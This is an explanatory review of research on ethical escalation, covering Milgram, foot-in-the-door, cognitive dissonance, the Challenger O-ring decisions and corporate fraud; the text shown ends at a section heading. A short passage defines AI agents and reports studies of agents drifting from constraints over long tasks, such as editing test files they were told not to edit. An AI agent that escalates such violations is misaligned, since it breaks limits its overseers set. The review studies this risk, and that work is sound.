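# How small ethical violations escalate into larger ones, in people and in AI agents

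## What counts as escalation and how it can be tested

Ethical escalation is an increase in the severity of someone's wrongdoing over time. Warnings about it date back at least to the third century, when Liu Bei, ruler of one of China's Three Kingdoms, told his son in his will not to commit evil deeds, however small. *Do Not Commit Evil Even if It is Small* (Ou, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a review of the modern research, opens with that advice. Since the 1960s psychologists have tested parts of the idea that small wrongs lead to big ones in the laboratory, and other researchers have looked for evidence of it inside companies. More recently, computer scientists have begun to ask whether AI systems that work through long tasks also escalate. The results are mixed, partly because the idea can mean several things.

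A familiar example is Bernard Madoff, a New York financier who pleaded guilty in March 2009 to running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. In the court transcript, *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2009), he said that when he began he believed the scheme "would end shortly" and that he could get himself and his clients out of it. He dated the start to the early 1990s, when a recession made investing hard and his institutional clients still expected him to beat the market. So he claimed to follow a trading strategy but made no trades. To cover that lie, he sent clients false statements, filed false audit reports, lied under oath to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2006 and, in later years, wired money between New York and London to imitate trading. By the end, prosecutors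 said, he was telling clients that he held nearly $65 billion for them, when he had only a small fraction of it.

Madoff's account begins with a serious fraud and includes no minor, excusable lapse before it. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to the 1980s at the latest, and Diana Henriques, a reporter who interviewed Madoff in prison, told the Carnegie Council (2011) that she thought he had lied to her about the date. His best-known remark on the subject, that one takes a little and "before you know it, it snowballs into something big", seems to have been about somebody else. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School presented it in a press release as Madoff's description of the slippery slope. But according to ABC7 New York, the remark comes from his secretary, who recalled him saying it years earlier about a client's secretary arrested for embezzlement.

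### Three claims, and an argument that resembles them

Escalation means that one actor's violations become more severe, whether or not they become more frequent. An employee who pads an expense claim by $20 every week for a year commits many violations but does not escalate, while one who pads a claim by $20 in January and another by $2,000 in June does. Frequency and severity are easy to confuse in experiments because many tasks permit only one kind of lie. If people lie in 30 percent of early rounds and 50 percent of late ones, they are lying more often, but their lies may not be more severe.

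The *repetition claim* holds that committing a violation makes the same actor's next one likelier or larger. Testing it means comparing what people do after a violation with what the same people would have done without it, and that is harder than it sounds. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023), in *On the Highway to Hell*, set out the alternative clearly, although their subject was how observers predict other people's conduct and not whether the predictions come true. On one view a bad act merely reveals a stable character: a man who steals on Monday is likelier than average to steal on Friday, but he was just as likely to steal the Friday before. On the other view the Monday theft changes him. Only the second is the repetition claim. (The participants in these studies leaned towards the second view, which may help to explain why the idea feels so obvious.)

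The *path claim* is that people are more likely to commit a given large violation when they reach it by small steps than when someone offers it to them all at once. The *observer claim* is that onlookers accept wrongdoing more readily when it grows slowly than when it appears suddenly.

One of these claims can be true when another is not. A first violation might make the next one more likely, while the direct offer still produces more large violations because many people refuse the first step and never reach the later ones. An auditor might also overlook a slowly growing fraud that the fraudster had planned in full on the first day. In that case the observer claim would hold, but the repetition claim would not explain why the fraud grew.

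All three differ from the slippery-slope argument in logic, which is a way of arguing against a first step. Its usual form, according to Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025) in *And the Next Thing You Know*, is that if we allow a fairly innocuous action A, a much worse consequence C will follow, often through intermediate steps, so we should not allow A. Their everyday example starts with one cookie and ends with ten extra pounds. In politics, A is typically a policy, such as gun registration, and C a harsher one, such as a ban on guns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* lists the form among the standard fallacies because such chains tend to contain weak links. Even if each of five steps is 80 percent likely given the one before, the chain reaches the end only about a third of the time. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, holds that some arguments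 of this kind are reasonable. In his analysis, a slope is slippery when the sequence runs through a gray area with no clear stopping point, and people who have entered that area can no longer control whether they stop.

Walton also quotes a definition by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in which decision A raises the probability that "others will bring about decision B". These others are different actors, such as a later legislature that passes a severe law after an earlier one passed a mild law, and neither need have done anything wrong. The repetition and path claims, however, concern what happens to a single actor, and an experiment can check them because they are claims about frequencies. Psychologists often call their finding the "slippery slope effect", which causes confusion. Ou and colleagues use that name, but in the same review they warn against the fallacy and say that the effect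 is a tendency and never a necessity.

### How a small violation might lead to a larger one

*Rationalization* means justifying to oneself an act one would otherwise condemn, for example by thinking "everyone does it" or "no one got hurt." *Moral disengagement* is Albert Bandura's broader term for the ways people switch off self-blame. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, sorts them by what the person reinterprets. People may recast the act by giving it a worthy purpose or a milder name, or by comparing it with something worse. They may also minimize their own part in it ("I was following orders"), play down the harm, or blame and dehumanize the victim.

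Bandura describes a gradual version of this. People begin with acts they can tolerate with some discomfort, repetition wears away their self-reproach, and the acts grow more ruthless. His example is a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions. At first the guard would think about it at home, but eventually "it was just another job". This case shows discomfort fading without escalation, because the guard kept performing the same act. Bandura also describes "rapid radical shifts", especially in armies, which turn civilians into fighters by redefining killing as a duty. Since moral disengagement can be sudden or gradual, evidence that wrongdoers had disengaged is not by itself evidence that small violations led to larger ones.

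*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Here, the response is the discomfort of acting wrongly. A *reference point* is the level against which a person judges something as large or small. For example, an employee's false expense claims might rise in $20 steps until they reach $500. The last claim is a $500 theft, but if the previous claim is the reference point, it seems like only $20 more than usual. The two mechanisms make different predictions. If habituation causes escalation, twenty identical small violations should prepare a person for a large one. If a shifting reference point causes it, the small violations have to grow, because identical ones would keep the reference point low and the large violation would still seem large.

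Researchers now ask the same questions about AI agents. A language model is a program trained to continue text. It becomes an *agent* when software lets it pursue a task through a sequence of actions, such as running code or reading files, and feeds each result back to it. Its *context* is the text available to it when it produces the next step, which consists of its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. A *constraint* is a limit on how the agent may pursue the task, such as "do not edit the test files", set by its instructions, permissions or stated principles. *Reinforcement learning* is a training method in which developers score a model's attempts and adjust its internal parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely, so a rewarded violation changes the model itself. During a task the parameters normally stay fixed, and an early violation can then influence a later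 one only through what it leaves in the context or in files the agent has changed. The full record of an agent's steps in one task is its *trajectory*. *Drift* is a change in how closely the agent adheres to its goal or constraints over the trajectory, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried to measure it.

### The gradual and abrupt conditions

The standard experiment on the path claim randomly assigns people to a gradual condition, where the temptation rises in small steps, or an abrupt condition, where it jumps to the same final level at once. Both conditions have the same number of rounds, and the researchers compare cheating in the last round.

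Ou and colleagues describe a version with mental arithmetic. Participants solve addition and subtraction problems on a screen and must press the space bar at the start of each one to stop the answer from appearing after a few seconds. The computer records who lets it appear. The problems get harder each round in the gradual arm, but stay easy until the final round in the abrupt arm. Other versions raise the pay instead. In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) paid one group $0.25, then $1.00, then $2.50 for each puzzle that participants said they had solved. They paid the other group nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per puzzle in the third.

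Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but under a pay schedule like that one, their experiences then differ in many ways besides how steeply the pay changes.

People in the gradual arm have a financial incentive to cheat in three rounds, while people in the abrupt arm have one in only a single round. The gradual group therefore gets more practice at cheating, and can learn how to do it and how many extra puzzles they can claim before the number looks suspicious. They can also learn that cheating goes unpunished. Someone who cheats in round one without being punished has good reason to think cheating is safe, and may cheat more in round three for that reason alone, even if their conscience and reference point haven't changed.

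A participant who overclaims by two puzzles in every paid round also takes more money in the gradual arm ($7.50) than in the abrupt one ($5.00). The extra gain could make further cheating more or less appealing, and the way gains add up does seem to matter. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, had 76 students roll a computerized die over 20 rounds and write down the first result of each round, with higher numbers earning more. The students believed that nobody could check. The share who lied rose over the rounds when one randomly chosen round determined the pay, but rose and then fell when every round counted towards the total. The two groups differed reliably in this pattern but not in how much they lied overall. The evidence is modest, because each group had only 38 students, all of whom had said they came for the money, and it concerns how often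 people lied, not how severely. Still, it shows that a payment rule can create or remove an upward trend that a reader might otherwise attribute to moral decline.

One fix is to pay the abrupt group a low flat rate in the early rounds, say $0.25, $0.25 and then $2.50. That group can then cheat early, practice, and learn that no one is watching. But its members can also commit small violations before the large one, so the comparison now tests whether the size of the final jump matters rather than whether small violations do. Testing both requires more than one control arm.

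The remaining confound is selection, which occurs when researchers follow only the people who took the first step. Those people were already more willing to cheat. An invented example shows how much this can distort the results.

### One hundred people on each path

Researchers give 100 people the chance to commit a small violation. Forty take it, and 20 of those 40 go on to commit a large one. The researchers give 100 other people the chance to commit the large violation without offering the small one first, and 30 take it.

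Half of the small violators escalated. Set beside the 30 percent who accepted the direct offer, that looks like strong support for the slippery slope. But the 50 percent describes a group from which the 60 most reluctant people have already gone, and the 30 percent describes everybody. The path claim needs the same base on both sides:

- gradual path: 40/100 × 20/40 = 20 large violations per 100 people
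- direct offer: 30 large violations per 100 people

The gradual path produced fewer large violations. To produce as many, 30 of the 40 who committed a small violation would have had to go on to a large one, a rate of 75 percent.

The example doesn't support the repetition claim either. If random assignment made the groups alike, about 30 people in the first group would also have accepted the large violation if they had been offered it outright. Suppose, as seems natural, that all 30 were among the 40 who accepted the small one. Only 20 of those 40 went on to commit the large violation, so on that assumption the small one held people back, perhaps because some felt they had already taken enough. Half of the small violators can therefore escalate even when the first step makes the next one less likely.

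The example assumes that the 60 people who refused the small violation never commit the large one, but in the standard experiment they face the final temptation like everyone else. If ten of them gave in, both paths would lead to 30 large violations, so researchers must count everyone they assigned to each arm. With only 100 people per arm, a gap between 20 and 30 could also easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favor of the gradual path to 22 points against it.

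### Why scandals cannot settle the path claim

Much of the popular case for the slippery slope comes from reasoning backwards from known outcomes. Robert Prentice, of the University of Texas at Austin, cites the accounting frauds at Enron and at WorldCom, whose whistleblower Cynthia Cooper wrote that people lose their footing one step at a time. He also cites the college football player Reggie Bush, who with his family ended up accepting $300,000 or more. Prentice says the bribery "probably started small", maybe with a limousine ride. That guess may be right, but it also shows how easily someone who knows how a case ended can assume it began with something small.

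Even perfect records of scandals would not solve the problem, because they can show only what share of large violators began small. The path claim compares the share of people who commit a large violation after being offered a small one first with the share who do so when offered the large one directly. Suppose the rates from the example stay the same, but small temptations are more common, so 1,000 people meet a small one first and 100 meet a large one directly. The first group produces 200 large violations and the second produces 30. An investigator who studies all 230 violators will find that 87 percent began with something minor, and may well conclude that small steps are the more dangerous route. Yet in this example, people offered the small violation first are a third less likely to commit a large one, at 20 percent against 30 percent. The investigator can't see this without data on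 the people who never committed a large violation, including the 600 who refused the small one and the 200 who committed it and stopped.

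## 1960s to 1990s: small first steps in studies of compliance and obedience

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, psychologists at Stanford University, published the first experiments to compare starting with a small step and going straight to a large one. The two field experiments, which did not involve wrongdoing, tested what they called the *foot-in-the-door technique* (making a small request first to win agreement to a larger one later). Freedman and Fraser compared people who received both requests with people who received only the large one, as a test of the path claim requires.

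In the first experiment a man telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them eight questions about the soaps they used at home. Three days later he called again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house, going through the cupboards to list every household product. Of the 36 women in this group, 19 agreed (53 percent). Among 36 women who heard only the large request, 8 agreed (22 percent). In a third group the women agreed to answer the soap questions but the caller never asked them, and 33 percent accepted the visit. In a fourth the caller only described his organization, and 28 percent accepted. Actually doing the small favor may therefore have mattered, although a gap between 33 and 22 percent is weak evidence in groups of 36.

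In the second experiment, residents were asked at their doors to put a big, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Only 17 percent of those who had received no earlier request agreed. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked other residents for a small favor. Of those asked to display a three-inch sign about safe driving, 76 percent later accepted the lawn sign. Other groups were first asked for a favor that differed from the large request in topic, form or both, such as signing a petition to keep California beautiful, and about 47 percent of each group accepted the lawn sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favor come to see themselves as people who go along with requests and support good causes.

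Later research found a smaller effect than Freedman and Fraser had. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) pooled the available studies and found a correlation of .17 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. That is roughly the difference between 42 and 58 percent agreement. On the same scale, the strongest contrasts in Freedman and Fraser's two experiments come to about .32 and .59. *Influences of past moral behavior* (Ferguson, 2024) reports a standardized difference of 0.44 in favor of consistency with past behavior for foot-in-the-door studies that asked people to help someone or support a good cause. This effect is modest, but somewhat larger than the 1984 estimate.

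Dillard and colleagues concluded that the foot-in-the-door technique works only when the topic is prosocial. In Ferguson's synthesis of 217 effects of an initial good act, one good act reliably led to another only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests. In some other studies, a good act made bad behavior more likely, a pattern known as moral licensing. The foot-in-the-door literature therefore gives little direct reason to expect that a small wrong will lead to a large one, though it does show that people who have helped a little will often help more.

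The effect also depends on who makes the second request, and when. In *When Manipulation Backfires* (1999), Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger had either the same person or someone new make the second request, either immediately or two days later. The first request lowered agreement to the second when the same person asked again immediately, but raised it in the other three combinations. This makes it harder to explain Milgram's obedience experiment as a foot-in-the-door effect, because there the same man gave one order after another with hardly a pause.

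### Thirty switches

Stanley Milgram began that experiment at Yale University in August 1961. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes how 40 men from the New Haven area came to the laboratory for what they thought was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher" and an accomplice the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher then read out word pairs and gave the learner what he believed was an electric shock for each wrong answer. The only real shock was a 45-volt sample given to each teacher.

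The shock generator had 30 switches in a row, rising in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. Labels under the switches ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". After every wrong answer, the teacher had to move up one switch, announce its voltage and press it. A practice round had already taken him to 105 volts before he started again at 15.

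The learner made no sound until the 300-volt shock, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again after 315 volts and was silent from then on. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four fixed replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

All 40 men gave the 300-volt shock, and 26 of them (65 percent) went all the way to 450 volts. Fourteen Yale psychology students, given a full description of the setup, had predicted on average that about 1 percent would go that far. The table shows Milgram's counts of where the men stopped, from 300 volts on.

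| Shock ordered | Men still taking part | Men who refused | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 300 volts | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 315 volts | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 330 volts | 35 | 4 | 11.4% |
| 345 volts | 31 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 360 volts | 29 | 1 | 3.4% |
| 375 volts | 28 | 1 | 3.6% |
| 390 volts | 27 | 1 | 3.7% |
| 405 to 450 volts | 26 | 0 | 0% |

Refusals became rarer as the shocks grew stronger, a pattern that fits two explanations equally well. Each shock may have made the next one easier to give. The pattern could also come from selection, if the men who minded most quit at 315 and 330 volts and those who remained had been readier to obey all along.

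The men's behavior during the sessions is harder to reconcile with fading discomfort. Milgram reports that they sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, especially when giving the stronger shocks. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, and one had a seizure so violent that the experimenter stopped the session. One observer described a confident businessman who turned within 20 minutes into a "twitching, stuttering wreck" and still obeyed to the end. Some men stayed calm throughout, but for many others the strain seems to have risen with the voltage, and they kept going despite it.

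### Did the small steps matter?

Milgram's 1963 article lists 13 features of the experiment that might explain the obedience or the strain, including Yale's reputation, the apparent scientific purpose, the fact that both men had volunteered, and the lack of time to think. The list doesn't include the size of the steps between shocks. Milgram came closer to that explanation in his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, where he argued that each shock makes it harder for the teacher to refuse the next, because stopping would mean admitting that what he had done so far was wrong.

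In 1981 the psychologist Steven Gilbert made the fullest case that the small steps between shocks contributed to obedience in Milgram's experiments. He argued that each switch on the shock board worked as a foot in the door for the next. A man who has just given 195 volts has little reason to balk at 210, and nothing marks that switch as the place to stop. In his view, people need a change in the kind of act before they can refuse without seeming inconsistent, and the board by itself never provided one.

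Gilbert's evidence was where participants stopped. In a later version of the experiment, the learner first demanded to be let out at 150 volts, and Burger (2011) recounts in *Alive and well after all these years* that participants were more likely to quit at that point than at any other. In the 1963 version, where the first protest came at 300 volts, nobody quit before 300, and 9 of the 14 who refused did so immediately after one of the two bursts of pounding. The stopping point shifted with the timing of the protest rather than staying at a fixed voltage, much as one would expect from Gilbert's argument.

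However, a simpler explanation doesn't depend on the small steps. People who stopped when the learner objected may have done so because of the objection itself. Dominic Packer, who analyzed several of Milgram's experiments together in 2008, argued that at 150 volts participants had to decide whether the learner's right to be released outweighed the experimenter's wish to go on. Most of those who decided against the learner at that point never reversed the decision. Burger puts the chance that someone who went past 150 volts would continue to the end at 79 percent, but that figure describes people who had already shown they were willing to ignore the learner's request to be released.

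Milgram's experiments cannot show whether the gradual increase in shocks raised obedience, because he never varied it. He ran more than 20 versions, moving the learner closer, sending the experimenter out of the room or adding other participants who refused, but he used the same shock board in all of them. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of these versions, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6 percent went to the maximum. It identified eight factors that influenced obedience, such as how directive the experimenter was and how close the teacher was to the learner, but it could not test the effect of step size.

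Burger guesses that "few, if any" participants would have pressed the 450-volt switch if Milgram had asked them to start there. He is probably right, but a low number would be hard to interpret. Participants might refuse just because an experimenter who orders a 450-volt shock for a first mistake on a memory test would seem irrational. Participants who increased the voltage gradually also learned how the learner responded. In the 1963 version, they gave 19 shocks without hearing a complaint, so by 300 volts they had some reason to think the learner could tolerate the shocks.

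In an experiment published in 2016, Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb of SWPS University in Poland compared a graded series of shocks with a single serious one, asking some participants to go directly to the 150-volt switch. The result does not seem to have supported Gilbert's interpretation. Grzyb and Doliński (2017) cite the experiment in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* when they write that his interpretation "has not been demonstrated empirically yet", although they consider repeated foot-in-the-door requests highly effective elsewhere.

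Ethics rules limit modern versions of the experiment to the first ten switches, which go up to 150 volts. Nearly everyone gets that far. In the ordinary condition of the 2017 study, 17 of 20 people pressed all ten switches, and in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), Grzyb and Dolinski report 36 of 40. These versions can show whether people need a gradual approach to reach 150 volts, but not whether they need one to reach 450.

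In one of Milgram's variations, participants chose the shock level themselves, with all 30 switches in front of them and no order to move up. Only 2.5 percent went up to the highest shock. This shows that the small steps, whatever they contributed, were not enough without someone insisting that participants take them.

### What else kept people going

Several rival explanations have better support than the steps do. The most striking numbers support the idea that people dreaded a confrontation with the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which an average of 11 percent of participants went to the end in conditions where they could stop without openly defying him, compared with 55 percent in conditions where stopping meant a direct clash. The board was the same in all of Milgram's versions, so the steps can't explain that gap, although they might have raised obedience in every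 version.

Obedience also fell in one of Milgram's versions when participants watched two supposed fellow teachers refuse, one after 150 volts and the other after 210. Only 10 percent then continued to 450. Burger found no such drop in his partial replication, where a single fellow teacher quietly declined to go past 90 volts. He also coded what participants said during the sessions, and 67 percent of those who stopped early made at least one remark suggesting that they felt responsible for the learner, compared with 12 percent of those who obeyed throughout. This correlation fits the idea that people harm others more readily when they can hand the responsibility to someone else, but people who were already about to quit may have talked about responsibility to justify quitting.

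Milgram may also have designed the procedure to get this result. According to historical work reviewed in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique, he refined the details of the experiment until they produced high rates of compliance. If so, the graded shock board was one of many features chosen because they seemed to increase compliance, and the 65 percent figure is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them.

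### Self-perception and consistency

Psychologists' explanations for the foot-in-the-door effect also apply to the repetition claim in general, because they describe how doing one thing might change what a person does next. Burger (1999) reviewed the technique in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* and identified six processes that a small request can set off, including self-perception, a desire for consistency, commitment and conformity. He argued that their combined effects explain when the technique works.

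The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often infer their own attitudes from what they see themselves do, an idea called *self-perception*. A woman who answers a stranger's questions about soap may conclude that she is a helpful person, and then act like one. Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham tested this in a field experiment published in 1975, *To comply or not comply*. They asked 30 people to answer 8 survey questions, which practically everyone would agree to do, and 32 others to answer 50, which practically everyone would refuse. They then asked both groups to answer 30 questions for a different organization. People who had accepted the small request agreed to this second one more often than a control group did, and people who had refused the large request agreed less often, as self-perception predicts. The design also largely avoids the selection problem, because a first request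 that practically everyone accepts does not single out people who were already more willing to help.

Under self-perception theory, whether a small wrong leads to more depends on how the person explains it. A clerk who steals $5 might conclude that he is the sort of person who steals, and steal more. But people generally dislike that conclusion, so he might decide instead that the $5 was a loan, and self-perception would then not push him towards another theft. Payment also weakens the inference, because someone who was paid to act can attribute the act to the money. Most small violations come with an incentive, and Dillard and colleagues found that the foot-in-the-door effect depended on whether the first request came with one.

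*Consistency* is people's desire to match their present behavior to their past behavior, whatever they think the past behavior says about them. It explains why a man who has given 20 shocks might find it embarrassing to refuse the twenty-first. It can also work against escalation, since a person who has turned down several small bribes may refuse a large one partly to stay consistent.

### Cognitive dissonance and its multilab test

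The oldest explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. When people act against their attitudes, they feel an unpleasant tension, and they often relieve it by changing the attitude to fit the act. A manager who thinks of herself as honest but misleads a customer might decide that the lie was harmless. She then has less reason to avoid the next lie, or a bigger one.

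Most of Milgram's participants did not persuade themselves that they were doing little harm. Many condemned the shocks as senseless while they were giving them. When an interviewer asked afterwards how painful the last few shocks had been, on a scale from 1 to 14, the average answer was 13.4. Dissonance theorists reply that dissonance arises mainly when people feel they acted freely, and a man who has just heard "You have no other choice" can blame the experimenter. But if that is right, dissonance explains very little of the participants' behavior.

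Researchers test the role of free choice with a standard experiment called *induced compliance*. They get people to write an essay against their own opinion, telling some that they may decline and giving the others no choice. They then measure everyone's opinion. In the classic studies, people who had a choice shifted their opinions further towards the essay's position than people who had none.

Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) led a test of this finding in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based the procedure on a well-known experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper and added a group that wrote about a neutral topic. Being free to decline the essay made no significant difference to people's opinions. But people who argued against their own view ended up closer to the essay's position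 than those who wrote the neutral essay, whether or not they had that freedom. The pattern held across laboratories and under different ways of measuring opinion and excluding participants.

Critics replied in the same journal that the usual instructions create an illusion of choice more than real control over the act. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*, answered for the replication team. The objection has some force, because if people in the "no choice" group also felt free to refuse, both groups would have felt dissonance and changed their attitudes. But the same result would appear if writing an argument persuades the writer without dissonance, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

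The multilab test removes some of the support for dissonance theory as an explanation of escalation, because it weakens the claim that freely chosen acts change people more than compelled ones. Writers relied heavily on that claim when they used dissonance to explain why a voluntary small fraud should lead to a large one. It remains plausible that acting against an attitude can shift the attitude, and that the shift makes a further act easier. But writing an essay is different from committing fraud, and a changed opinion on a questionnaire doesn't show that the person will later do something worse.

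### Staub, Bandura and violence by steps

Ervin Staub extended the idea of small steps from laboratory studies to mass violence. In *The Roots of Evil* (1989) he described a "continuum of destruction", along which groups move from insults and discrimination to beatings and eventually killing. He thought that people learn by doing, so those who harm someone come to see the victim as less worthy of concern, partly because they want to believe that the world is just and that people who suffer deserve it. Bystanders who do nothing also come to care less about the victims, and their silence encourages the perpetrators.

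Staub's examples include the torturers of the Greek military regime of 1967 to 1974. The military police first had recruits guard prisoners, then watch torture, then join group beatings, and finally torture prisoners themselves. The trainers evidently believed this gradual approach worked. But they also chose recruits for their obedience and politics and treated them brutally during training, so the case can't show how much the steps contributed.

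A further problem with whole societies is that violence can escalate even if few individuals become more violent, because different people may take the different steps. To illustrate escalation in Nazi Germany, Grzyb and Doliński sketch a sequence in which people begin by painting a Star of David on a Jewish shop window, then throw a stone through it, and eventually take part in murder. For this to count as evidence, a historian would have to show that the same individuals went through the sequence, and that Germans who had never painted a window were less likely to kill when ordered to.

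Bandura's gradual version of moral disengagement is close to Staub's account, but the change it describes is the fading of the perpetrator's self-reproach. Both accounts can explain why a perpetrator's attitude to victims hardens, and unlike dissonance theory, neither requires the first act to be freely chosen. Participants in Milgram's sessions grew more distressed, so the sessions don't show self-reproach wearing away. But they are a weak test of Bandura's idea, because a single laboratory session is very short compared with the 126 executions that Bandura's prison guard took part in. Experiments on cheating have since measured moral disengagement directly, beginning in 2015 with a comparison of gradual and abrupt conditions.

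### Killing bugs

In 2007, Andy Martens and colleagues randomly assigned people to do more or less harm and then let them decide how much further harm to do, which none of the studies described so far had done. In three experiments they called "Killing Begets Killing", they gave participants live bugs and asked them to drop the bugs into a modified coffee grinder and grind them up. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. The experimenters first controlled how many bugs each participant dropped in, during what they called a practice task. Participants then had a timed period in which they could drop in as many or as few as they liked.

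In the first two experiments, people who had killed more bugs during practice went on to kill more by choice, but only if they had said they saw some similarity between themselves and bugs. Martens and colleagues had expected this because, on their account, people kill again to justify having killed before, and killing a creature one feels some kinship with needs more justification. In the third experiment, among people who had killed more at the start, those who went on to kill more showed a more favorable change in mood, which also fits this account.

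This is better evidence for the repetition claim than anything in the obedience studies, because participants were assigned by chance, not by willingness, to do more or less harm at first. But the effect was confined to people who feel similar to bugs, and a result like that can easily fail to replicate. Practice could also explain the effect, since it makes people quicker with the grinder, though Martens, Spee Kosloff and Lydia Eckstein Jackson reported in 2010 that initial killing increased later killing beyond the effect of practice. The outcome was the number of bugs killed, and the second task offered participants nothing worse to do than the first, so the harm increased in frequency but not in severity.

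## 1990s to 2014: rising targets and routine rule-breaking in organizations

Wrongdoing inside an organization can grow for years and reach a scale that no laboratory could reproduce. Researchers who studied such cases from the 1990s on mostly started from known failures, so their work cannot settle whether small violations lead to larger ones. It is more useful for explaining how violations can grow, and some of its explanations don't require anyone's conscience to change.

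### Accepting damage to the O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Each joint was sealed by two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, each 0.28 inches thick. In the original design, hot gas was never supposed to reach the O-rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, came to accept that gas was reaching them. The book relies heavily on documents that the presidential commission on the accident had collected.

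| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How they dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | They blamed the putty that shielded the ring and changed how workers applied it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints, up to 0.040 inches | They calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and tests suggested that a ring would seal with 0.095 inches missing |
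| January 1985 | Soot had passed two primary rings after the coldest launch so far | They called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had damaged the backup | NASA imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |

Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. When a sign of danger appeared, engineers formally recognized the higher risk, studied it and declared it acceptable, and the next shuttle flew. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, thought this reasoning was badly wrong. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because a ring had eroded only a third of the way to failure. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant the engineers did not understand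 the joint.

The damage varied from flight to flight, and nobody chose it, but the amount of damage the engineers would accept grew. "Deviance" in Vaughan's phrase means a departure from how the joint should have performed, and she did not think the people involved were cheating. She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, but she concluded that they had largely followed NASA's rules, which allowed waivers. If she is right, the case is a clear example of a shifting reference point but not of ethical escalation.

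Some engineers remained alarmed by the damage. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo that the seals could cause a loss of life. On the night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued against flying with the seals colder than 53°F, their temperature on the January 1985 flight. NASA managers objected that the engineers were proposing a new limit on the eve of a launch, without data that clearly supported it, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Their own earlier approvals had left even these engineers with the burden of proof.

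After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA had similarly accepted foam strikes on earlier flights. But NASA also accepted many other shuttle anomalies that never hurt anyone.

### How corrupt practices become routine

In 2003, the management researchers Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand applied the idea of normalization to deliberate corruption. They described three processes that reinforce one another. In *institutionalization*, a corrupt act becomes routine, so people perform it without thinking much about whether it is right. Rationalization works as it does in individuals, except that the group supplies the excuses. *Socialization* teaches newcomers to perform the practice and accept it.

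*Business As Usual*, a University of Arkansas article, gives Anand's example of a national pharmacy chain that billed Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. Medicare wrongly denied about 10 percent of the chain's claims and did not correct the errors, so a pharmacy official decided to submit every tenth claim twice. The official's excuse was that the company took only what Medicare owed it. On simple assumptions, this is true. If Medicare denies 100 of 1,000 equal claims and then pays 90 of the 100 duplicates, the pharmacy is still short by 10 claims. The practice continued after the official left, and the clerk who typed in the duplicates did not know why.

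In Anand's account, the pharmacy repeated its fraud on every tenth claim for years, but the fraud never got worse. Institutionalization and rationalization explain why a violation persists, but not why it grows.

Ashforth and Anand come closest to the path claim when they describe gradual socialization. In incrementalism, one of their routes into corruption, a group first asks a newcomer for a slightly improper act and then for worse ones, much as the Greek military police trained their torturers. But newcomers can also learn a fully developed practice straight away. Jenkins and Delbridge (2017), in *Trusted to Deceive*, studied a British company they call VoiceTel, whose receptionists answered telephones for other businesses and pretended to be sitting in the clients' offices. This was legal, and the company had done it from the start. Of the 48 receptionists interviewed, 30 talked about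 lying as part of the job. They had felt uncomfortable at first, but this passed, and many came to enjoy doing it well.

Jenkins and Delbridge had not planned to study deception and relied on employees' memories of their early days, so the evidence that their discomfort faded is indirect. If the memories are accurate, people at VoiceTel got used to lying without any escalation by the company.

Staff turnover raises the same problem as violence by whole societies, because different people may take the successive steps. If each new manager overstates sales by more than the last one, the company's violations escalate even though no individual manager's lies grow.

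### The last act as the benchmark

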